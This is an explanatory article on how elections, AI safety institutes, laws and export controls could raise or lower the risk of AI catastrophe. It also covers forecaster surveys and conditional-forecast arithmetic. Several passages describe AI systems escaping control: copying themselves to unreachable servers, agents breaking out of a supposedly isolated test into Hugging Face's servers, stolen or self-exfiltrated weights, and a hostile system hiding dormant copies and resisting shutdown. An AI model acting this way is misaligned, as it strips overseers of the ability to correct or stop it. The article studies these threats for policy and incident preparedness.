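# How elections, AI safety institutes and other political events could change the risk of an AI catastrophe

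## What does it mean for a political event to shift AI risk?

On 2 November 2023, the British government founded the AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities. On 5 November 2024, Americans elected Donald Trump to a second term as president. The institute was set up solely to work on AI, whereas the election decided who would govern the country where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters. Whether either event changed the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on how high the risk already was and what would have happened without the event.

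The fear of losing control of AI goes back to the early decades of computing, when Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced it. In its usual modern form, the fear is that a company will train a system that can plan and act for long periods, that the system will acquire goals its makers did not intend, and that people will be unable to correct it or switch it off. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes "humanity losing control of AI completely" as an extreme but most unlikely risk, at the far end of a list that starts with bias and misinformation.

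### The terms

The numbers in these examples are illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic AI risk | The probability that advanced AI causes human extinction, permanent disempowerment or deaths on a very large scale | A forecaster at 5% sees one chance in twenty of such an outcome |
| Loss of control | AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them | A system copies itself to servers that its developer cannot reach and keeps running |
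| Baseline risk | A person's probability of catastrophe before learning whether the event in question happens | On the eve of an election, a voter puts the risk at 8% |
| Counterfactual effect | The difference between the risk if an event happens and the risk if it does not, with everything the event did not cause held fixed | The voter thinks 8.1% if one candidate wins and 7.9% if the other does, a difference of 0.2 percentage points |
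| Contingent event | An event that could easily have gone otherwise and whose consequences would not have come about anyway | A governor hesitates for weeks, then signs a bill that no other state was going to pass |
| Basis point | One hundredth of a percentage point, or 1 in 10,000 | The risk falls from 8.00% to 7.99% |

Loss of control has no agreed definition, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collects several. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, the term covers advanced systems that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, apply it wherever human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system adequately, with consequences that could be catastrophic. An AI agent that did grave damage before its operators shut it down might meet RAND's definition but would not meet the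 Singapore one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses a stricter definition than RAND's, under which regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly. According to the report, loss of control would require systems that have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity.

Loss of control and catastrophe overlap but are different risks. A terrorist could cause a catastrophe without any loss of control by using an obedient AI model to design a pathogen, and a system that escaped its developer's control might do limited harm. A political event can therefore change one risk without changing the other.

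### Importance, news and effect

Many major political events barely affect the risk of an AI catastrophe. A presidential election alters taxes, courts, trade and immigration, but these change the risk only if they influence, even indirectly, how companies build AI systems or how governments monitor them. A small testing office, by contrast, can matter for AI even if few voters know it exists.

Other events provide evidence about the risk. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone who raised their estimate of catastrophe after reading about it was learning something about what such agents could and would do, but the agents had been just as dangerous the day before. People in the field call a harmful or alarming incident short of catastrophe a warning shot. Warning shots make it easy to misread the politics that follows them.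 Suppose an AI system disables a power grid and a parliament passes a strict AI law a month later. A forecaster who had heard only about the vote might reasonably raise her estimate of catastrophe, because parliaments seldom act so fast unless something has frightened them, even though the law itself could have lowered the risk.

An event changed the risk if the risk is now different from what it would have been without the event. The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months assembling a team and which handed over its chair, Ian Hogarth, and its advisory board. If ministers had announced nothing on 2 November 2023, that team would probably have kept working for a while on a less permanent footing. The institute's effect should therefore be measured against the team's continued work, rather than against a Britain where no one tested AI models. The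 institute's limited powers also limit its effect. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says that it is not a regulator and is not responsible for decisions to release a model. *Our First Year*, by its director, Ilott, and chief technology officer, Leung, describes its tests as a basis on which governments can decide whether to intervene and stresses that they are not safety certificates. So the institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, can only have changed the risk by changing what companies and governments do.

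The election could easily have gone the other way, which meets half of the definition of a contingent event. The other half is in doubt because it is unclear how much the result affected what followed. Either candidate would have faced the same companies, rivalry with China and pace of technical progress, and some of the later events would have happened under both.

Four kinds of political event could plausibly change the risk: governments open or close AI safety institutes, voters elect presidents and legislators, legislatures pass laws that an executive signs or vetoes, and government attention shifts. Attention shifted in Britain, for example, when it decided to host the world's first AI Safety Summit in the same week that it launched its institute.

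### How far baselines differ

Any estimate of an event's effect starts from somebody's baseline, and baselines run from a small fraction of 1% to well over 50%.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
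| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October of that year. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on mostly short-range questions, and 80 specialists, 32 of them in AI. According to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised. Because forecasts about distant events couldn't be checked in time to award prizes, the organisers rewarded the people who best predicted what other participants would answer on those questions. The superforecasters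 who did best at this gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, lower than the median for superforecasters as a whole, though there were only 16 of them.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of argument neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views, and they suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. Recruitment may explain part of the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives much attention to extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

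Later events have not settled the dispute between the two groups. Once 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* showed that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025; the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening that soon, and the experts 8.6%. This is not a strong reason to trust the experts' baseline over the superforecasters', because across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had almost no relation to their view of the long-run danger.

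Low estimates of the risk in 2022 partly reflected doubt that the technology would arrive. In a questionnaire after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour) would arrive by 2070. The increase shows how they would respond to news about technology, but not what any government could do about the risk.

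The survey of AI safety leaders is the newest in the table and the least representative. It went to people attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on extinction risks, and the published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. The mean was 34.1%, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. Most people at such a meeting had already chosen to spend their careers on these risks, so the answers show what the field's leaders believe but are a poor guide to expert opinion in general. The question also did not mention AI, so some of the 25% reflects other causes, such as nuclear war. Respondents disagreed about what "disempowerment" covers, and one would not apply the term to a future in which human preferences still carried great weight, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

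AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers since 2016, surveys a much wider group. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the latest round, gives a median of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of 18.3%. Just over half of the researchers answered 10% or more. Only one in ten of those invited replied, and the survey probably underrepresents the leading AI companies because they now publish less at the venues it used to find researchers.

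Individual estimates vary more widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports estimates of more than 10% within a decade from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, and about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the period to 2050, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and some declined to give a number, saying too little is known.

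There is reason to distrust estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) points out that the normal way to hold forecasters to account is to set a deadline and wait, which is unsatisfactory when they predict that everyone will die. Estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public that accompanied a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Specialists hold firmer views and may be less affected by wording, but nobody tested this.

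Asking language models has not produced a better answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10.0% across 241 models, with nine in ten between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from overlapping human writing that includes surveys like these, so their agreement adds little evidence.

### What the baseline does to an effect

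Two people can disagree about whether an event was important without realizing that they agree about its effects and differ only in how high they thought the risk was beforehand. For example, both may think an event removes a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe. If one of them puts that risk at 25%, the median answer of the safety leaders, the event lowers it to 22.5%. That is a change of 250 basis points, or one chance in 40 of averting a catastrophe. If the other starts from 0.1%, close to the top-scoring superforecasters' figure for extinction, the event lowers the risk to 0.09%, which is a change of 1 basis point, or one chance in 10,000.

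The calculation is slightly rough, because a baseline is an average over two possibilities. If *q* is the probability that the event happens, and the event carries no news beyond its own effects, then

baseline = *q* × (risk if it happens) + (1 − *q*) × (risk if it does not).

If an event is as uncertain as a coin toss, someone who puts the risk at 25% must therefore believe it is about 26.3% without the event and 23.7% with it, so the effect is 263 basis points instead of 250. The formula also limits how large the effect can be. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot think it exceeds 0.2% either with or without such an event, so they cannot think the event raises or lowers the risk by more than 20 basis points. For someone at 25%, the limit is 5,000 basis points.

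A low baseline limits how much an event could raise the risk, but less so if the event is unexpected. The size of the increase then depends on why the baseline is low. Some participants in the 2022 tournament gave low estimates because they expected governments to regulate AI successfully. A forecaster who shares that view might put the risk at 0.05% if regulation succeeds and 5% if it fails, and be 99% sure that it will succeed. Her baseline is then about 0.1%. By her estimates, an event that made regulation fail when it would otherwise have succeeded would add 495 basis points to the risk. A second forecaster might also have a baseline of 0.1%, but because she thinks AI will never be capable enough to threaten anyone. She would expect the same event to make little difference.

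A published estimate may also cover only one of the two branches. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70%, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. His baseline could be much lower if he thinks those measures are likely and expects them to work well.

Researchers have rarely asked the same people to estimate AI risk both with and without a political event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close. In late 2025 its 272 experts rated 24 risks for the period to 2030, first under business as usual and then with pragmatic mitigations in place. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual, and five with the mitigations. The threshold for "catastrophic" was far below extinction, for example a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The mitigations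 were also a whole programme of measures by companies and governments together, and a single election or statute could supply only part of it.

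## How can a government's decisions raise or lower the risk?

Companies build the most capable AI models, so a government mostly affects the risk of losing control of these models by changing what the companies do. It can influence how fast a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) scales up, how long it tests a new model, who it gives access to and when it shuts the model down. Almost every policy could also backfire, which is why people who agree about the danger often disagree about what to do.

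### The pace of development

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips. Governments can restrict who buys these chips, refuse permits for the data centres and power lines that serve them, or forbid training runs above a certain size. Voters can slow construction too. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that Americans passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in November 2026. Much of the opposition concerns energy and water, but the restrictions still slow a developer that cannot build its next data centre elsewhere.

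Slower progress gives researchers more time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. This amounts to assuming that the problem takes 50 years to solve at a steady pace, and he calls the estimates very uncertain. By his figures, waiting adds little risk from other sources, because asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers together pose only about a 0.003% existential risk a year. Waiting is riskier if engineered pathogens or other new technologies are about to become dangerous and a well-behaved superintelligence could have protected people from them.

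The usual objection to a pause is that progress may surge when it ends. If factories keep making chips during the pause, developers resume with far more computing power than before, and capabilities may advance too fast for anyone to check them. People in the field call the unused computing power an overhang.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that stops for 12 months while the computing power available to it keeps growing. In the model, risk accumulates at a rate that depends on how dangerous the developer's current systems are. A pause at the start adds about 0.03 to the accumulated hazard during the wait and reduces it by about 0.20 afterwards (for small values, accumulated hazard is close to a probability). A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the developer spends it holding more dangerous systems. The reduction from an early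 pause comes from the surge in development that follows, which takes the developer through the later, riskier stages more quickly. Critics fear this same surge, and according to the paper it could add risk if danger grows more than proportionally with speed. Nobody has measured whether it does. A government could soften the surge by raising its limits in steps.

Export controls affect the pace of AI development in one country more than in another. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 such chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. In November 2026 the administration moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries without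 a licence. Rented chips supplied an estimated 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The article adds that American companies might take over the rented chips, in which case the rule would slow some developers and speed up others.

Export controls may also lead the restricted country to rely less on imported chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites analysts who think scarcity has pushed Chinese engineers to design around American parts and to get more out of each chip. But a company with more chips can adopt the same methods and gain more from them, so scarcity is still a handicap. Its effect on the risk of losing control of AI depends on whether the leading developers use their advantage to be more careful.

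### Duties before training or release

Governments can require developers to look for dangerous abilities before training or releasing a model, to write down how they will manage those abilities, or to wait for permission. *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and mitigate. American policy has relied more on requests. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

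A legal duty matters most when people inside a company disagree. A safety team that wants another month of testing is in a stronger position if skipping the tests would break the law. Its managers also lose less by agreeing if their competitors must wait too.

Ten days after the order, the US government showed that it could also compel developers to act. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Amazon had warned that users could get around the safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Washington Examiner's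 *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards. The episode, which lasted less than three weeks, is good evidence that officials can make a developer change a finished model, but they were worried about cyberattacks and published no criteria that other developers could follow.

Rules that apply at release also come too late to prevent some kinds of loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an OpenAI test that the company believed was isolated. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that regulators concentrate on the terms of release and give too little attention to how companies deploy and contain models. A duty that applies before training, or before a developer uses a model internally, would cover cases like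 the Hugging Face break-in.

Strict duties could push development abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export in the 1990s, but the methods spread through academic papers and free software. By 2000 it had largely given up. Frontier training is harder to move, because it needs enormous data centres and the United States and China control about 90% of the relevant computing power. Finished models are easier to move. Chinese developers now publish their models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run them. One of these models, Kimi K3, completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest American models. Rules that bind only American companies would leave such developers free to continue, although their models are slightly less capable.

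Denying foreigners access to a technology can also lead more countries to develop it. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to cut it off in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China all built satellite navigation systems of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the June directive to encourage other countries to build their own AI in the same way. The effect is limited because few countries can afford to train frontier models, but each new developer adds to the number that could lose control of an AI system.

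### What officials can see

Officials can't act on a danger they don't know about, and most of what they know about frontier models comes from the companies. Governments can learn more by testing models themselves, requiring developers to report incidents, and protecting employees who disclose problems. Barnett also suggests resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. He argues that without such an arrangement, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. Reporting rules can change behaviour even when nobody files a report, because managers who expect the government to hear about a model's escape have less reason to play it down.

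Testing AI models could raise the risk if officials take a passed test as proof of safety, or if learning what a model can do makes a government want those powers for itself. An official who learns that a model can find serious flaws in every major web browser might ask for more caution, or might ask for a military version. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that merely believing in an arms race can discourage international cooperation and safety precautions. In May 2026, for example, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier draft of his June order, saying he was unwilling to hinder America's lead over China, according to Manila Bulletin's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026).

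Keeping officials ignorant of what AI can do would do little to prevent racing, since developers advertise their models' capabilities. Openness might even reduce racing. Barnett proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their large data centres are and what their unreleased systems can do, so that each has less reason to assume the worst. Supporters of racing make the serious argument that a careless rival might otherwise reach dangerous systems first. That argument holds only if the leader can build a large enough lead and is willing to give up some of it for safety. Such a lead is harder to build because catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier.

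### The security of model weights

A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Barnett estimates that the weights of the leading open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could remove its safeguards and run it where its developer could not switch it off. A model that copied itself out of the developer's servers would be as hard to recover as a stolen one. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival state that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

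Governments can set security standards, warn companies about spies and punish unlicensed transfers of model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. Better security inside a company means fewer employees can reach the weights and hardware limits how much data can leave. These measures also make it harder for a model to escape, but they don't stop it from causing harm from inside the company with the access it already has.

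A government may decide to run AI development itself if the work needs security close to that of a weapons laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the US government, its allies and leading Western companies form a partnership to carry out the largest training runs, modelled partly on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A joint project could end the race between its member companies and protect their model weights together. It would also give whoever ran it control of the most powerful AI systems. Leaders could use obedient systems to seize power or make their rule permanent, which would be a catastrophe even if the AI stayed under human control. A rival state might also mistake the project for a weapons programme and speed up its own programme.

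The paper proposes involving several governments and requiring the project to be legitimate, peaceful and safe. Allies would be a real check only if they could stop a training run that the US government wanted. Governments can avoid much of the problem by requiring private companies to maintain strict security without taking them over.

### Agreements with rival states

Leaders know that their country may fall behind if it alone slows its developers. Developers also argue to governments, and managers to their staff, that someone else will build the dangerous system anyway. An agreement with a rival country weakens that argument.

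Under the strong agreement Barnett describes, states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, move large groups of chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track new chips from the factory. People could keep using existing models. States would also have to restrict some research, because estimates of algorithmic progress imply that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, developers could reach the same ability with a ninth of the computing power after two years, so a fixed limit would soon permit much more capable models.

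States seem unlikely to admit inspectors. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, but he thinks today's leaders probably won't accept similar monitoring of AI unless they come to fear it much more.

An agreement to pause could backfire if one side stopped and the other secretly continued. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how this danger changes as computing power grows. In the model, the time a violator needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a mutual pause to 5.7 months after two years of compliance, so inspectors would need to detect a violation much sooner in the later years. The initial 12 months is an assumption, but the decline is a reason to tighten inspection as an agreement ages. The model also finds that a country with a six-month lead can pause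 alone for at most a year before its rival overtakes it, even if it chooses the best moment. That result partly reflects a 12-month window built into the model, so it is weak evidence about how long a real lead would last.

### Responding to an incident

If prevention fails, the outcome depends on whether anyone can shut the AI system down in time. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response into containment and neutralisation. Responders first cut the system off from the data centres, networks, power and machinery it needs. They must then remove the threat before restoring service, since a hostile system might leave dormant copies on other devices. For accidents, such as many AI agents competing for resources faster than people can follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock markets. An AI system that deliberately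 resists would adapt to a fixed response, so he wants officials to prepare a series of stronger measures.

A government can prepare for an AI emergency by deciding who may order a shutdown and requiring developers to keep a working way to carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in Congress in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes.

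Giving a government one new power may achieve little by itself. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 government capabilities against a set of AI crises and judged that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them, with no substitute for any. A state that could order a shutdown but couldn't locate the servers would therefore still fail. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities and call the results illustrative. If the ratings are roughly right, the law or agency that supplies the last missing capability will help far more than the ones before it.

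Emergency powers can themselves cause harm. When Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Shutting down a power grid to stop an AI system could kill people who depend on it, and officials who know this may wait too long. Gruetzemacher proposes investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power, which would make a shutdown less harmful and the threat of one more credible. None of these measures would help if the system can no longer be stopped.

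### Why technical difficulty limits policy

Governments can give developers more time and stronger reasons to be careful, but they cannot legislate a solution to alignment. Policy matters most when a solution is within reach but a hurried company might miss it. If alignment is easy, developers will probably manage it even under poor policy, because they already have a commercial reason to make models follow instructions. If it is extremely hard, tests and incident reports may reveal problems that nobody knows how to fix.

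In an illustrative model, alignment has a 40% chance of being easy, a 40% chance of being moderately difficult and a 20% chance of being very hard.

| World | Weight | Risk under poor policy | Risk under good policy | Share of the total reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alignment is easy | 40% | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| Middle case | 40% | 30% | 15% | 6 points |
| Alignment is very hard | 20% | 90% | 85% | 1 point |
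| Weighted total | 100% | 30.4% | 23.4% | 7 points |

Under poor policy, the total risk is 0.4 × 1% + 0.4 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 30.4%. The same calculation for good policy gives 23.4%. Six of the seven points of difference come from the middle case, although the very hard case contributes more of the risk under poor policy (18 points, against 12 from the middle case).

A higher baseline risk therefore doesn't always mean that policy matters more. Someone who gives the very hard case 80% and the other two 10% each would put the risk at 75.1% under poor policy and 69.6% under good policy. She is far more worried than the person in the table, but she thinks good policy would lower the risk by only 5.5 points.

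The table assumes that under good policy, developers would still build the dangerous systems, only more carefully. If governments could instead enforce a halt that stopped anyone from building them for decades, that might reduce the risk most in the very hard case, which is why the most pessimistic people often favour a halt over better testing.

### When the dangerous period comes

The dangerous period begins when developers can build AI systems capable of escaping control and ends when they know how to prevent such escapes. The person in office matters directly only if this period falls within their term.

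Forecasts of when this might happen differ by decades. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave roughly a 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The current US presidential term ends in January 2029. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus predicted "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. Its prediction for the first general AI system was 2041 when McAleese consulted it four years earlier. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a median year of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming that it arrives before 2100.

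These forecasts describe different milestones. The institute's panel considered AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Clark's milestone is AI that can design its own successor, which a system could do while still being a poor lawyer. Both forecasts could therefore be right even if Clark's milestone arrives decades before the panel's. The danger could start before or after either milestone, since people could lose control of a less capable system or keep control of a more capable one.

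Suppose catastrophe would be five percentage points less likely if one candidate rather than the other held office during the dangerous period. If there is a 30% chance that the period falls in the coming term, the direct effect of the election is 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 points. If the chance is 3%, the effect is 0.15 points. These numbers are illustrative, but two voters who agree about the candidates could still differ tenfold on the election's importance because they disagree about when the dangerous period will come.

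For the voter with the longer timeline, most of a government's effect on the risk has to come from what outlasts its term. Executive decisions often don't last. The 2025 rule on chips and model weights, for example, was short-lived. Statutes, treaties and experienced agencies are harder to undo, but they take longer to build and may come too late if the dangerous period is two years away. Some mistakes are even harder to undo. Barnett considers a refusal to accept inspectors reversible, the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to undo. A president who left office long before the dangerous period could still have made it worse by allowing chips to spread beyond the reach of any later agreement.

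## How can the size of an event's effect be estimated?

To estimate how much an event such as a candidate winning the presidency or a law passing changes AI risk, forecasters have to compare the risk if it happens with the risk if it doesn't, even though only one of the two will ever occur. They can forecast both risks directly, or estimate each step that leads from the event to the risk.

### Comparing two forecasts

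The simplest method uses conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given on the assumption that some other event does or does not happen. The forecaster makes one for each case and subtracts:

difference = (risk if the event happens) − (risk if it does not).

Because a baseline is a weighted average of the two cases, a forecaster who has already stated one isn't free to pick any two numbers. Suppose, as an illustration, that her baseline is 10%, that she gives the event a 40% chance, and that she expects a risk of 8% if it happens. Then

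10% = 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × (risk if it does not happen),

and the missing number is (10% − 3.2%) / 0.6, or about 11.3%. The difference is therefore −3.3 percentage points, although she might have guessed −2 by comparing 8% with her baseline. This shortcut misleads most when the event is very likely. If she gave it a 90% chance, the same 8% would commit her to a risk of 28% without it, and she would probably want to change one of her answers.

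People's forecasts are often inconsistent at first. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes an expert who gives an outcome a 10% chance, then estimates its chance with and without a related event and finds that the new answers, weighted by the event's probability, average to 13%. This would happen if, for instance, the expert gave the event a 25% chance and the outcome a 28% chance with it and 8% without it. The post considers the mismatch useful because it shows that thinking about the event changed the expert's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute uses similar forecasts to measure value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to change an estimate after learning the answer to a question.

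The averaging rule can show that one person's beliefs contradict each other, but not whether those beliefs are true. Two people can each give consistent answers and still disagree about whether an event raises or lowers the risk.

### Risk factors and security factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term potential, the philosopher Toby Ord applies a similar comparison to conditions that could not destroy humanity by themselves. An existential risk factor raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor lowers it. In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's restatement, a risk factor may also work by reducing people's ability to respond to a catastrophe.

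Ord explains how to measure a risk factor in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a podcast interview. He imagines pressing a button that rules out war between great powers for the next century, and asks how far the total existential risk would fall:

contribution of a factor = (risk as things stand) − (risk with the factor removed).

He guesses that the button would remove about a tenth of the risk. He put the total risk from all causes at one in six, so great-power war contributes about one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. He was less definite about climate change, which he thought might contribute between 0.1% and 1%. For a security factor, such as better education, one would ask how far strengthening it would reduce the risk.

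Great-power war's contribution to the risk is smaller than the effect of an actual war, because a war may never happen. If the chance of war were one in three (an illustrative figure) and all the extra risk came from wars that broke out, a war would raise the risk by 5 percentage points. But Ord also counts the harm that the threat of war does in peacetime, when rivals build weapons and refuse to cooperate, so a war itself would add less than 5 points.

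Elections rarely remove a risk factor. If one candidate would make great-power war 10% less likely, and would reduce the peacetime harm in proportion, Ord's figures imply that electing that candidate lowers total existential risk by about 0.17 percentage points, only some of which would be AI risk.

Ord adds that the contributions of different factors overlap, so they need not sum to the total. If a treaty and a testing law would each halve whatever risk remained, then starting from 10%, either one alone would remove 5 percentage points, but the two together would remove 7.5 instead of 10. Other measures reduce risk more in combination than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a power to order shutdowns is useless until someone can locate the servers. Adding up separate estimates for an election, a law and an institute can therefore overstate or understate their combined effect.

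Ord also calls his idea dangerous. Almost everything affects existential risk in some way, and he worries that people will use this to justify continuing to work on whatever they already cared about. A candidate's supporters could make the same mistake, because they can nearly always find some way that their candidate's victory would make AI safer.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal effect

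Ord's imaginary button removes war without changing its causes. When people hear about a real event, they also learn something about its causes. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* gives an example from climate change. People reduced the risk by emitting less carbon than they would have under business as usual. Scientists also narrowed the likely range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This made the worst outcomes look less probable but did not change the climate.

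When a parliament passes a strict AI law after a disaster, the law can lower the risk, but it can also be a sign that the risk is high. In this illustration, a disaster happens only if AI is unusually hard to control, and the law cuts the risk by a fifth whether or not there has been a disaster.

| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that parliament passes the law | 70% | 5% |
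| Risk without the law | 20% | 5% |
| Risk with the law | 16% | 4% |

The law has an 18% chance of passing (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5%), and if it passes, there has probably been a disaster. The risk given that it passes is therefore

(0.14 × 16% + 0.04 × 4%) / 0.18 = 13.3%.

The same calculation gives a risk of 6.1% if the law does not pass, and the baseline is 7.4%. A forecaster who learns that the law has passed should raise her estimate from 7.4% to 13.3%. But if she took the gap between 13.3% and 6.1% as the law's effect, she would wrongly conclude that the law had added more than seven points to the risk, when in fact it lowers the risk in every case.

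She can't detect this mistake with the averaging rule, because 13.3% and 6.1% do average to 7.4%. To find the effect, she has to compare the risk with and without the law within each column. The law lowers the risk by 4 points after a disaster and by 1 point otherwise, so a law passed regardless of circumstances would lower it by 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 points on average. In the cases where this parliament would pass the law, most of which follow a disaster, the average reduction is 3.3 points. Both figures are causal effects. She needs the first to advise a parliament that hasn't yet seen a disaster, and the second to judge a law that has already passed.

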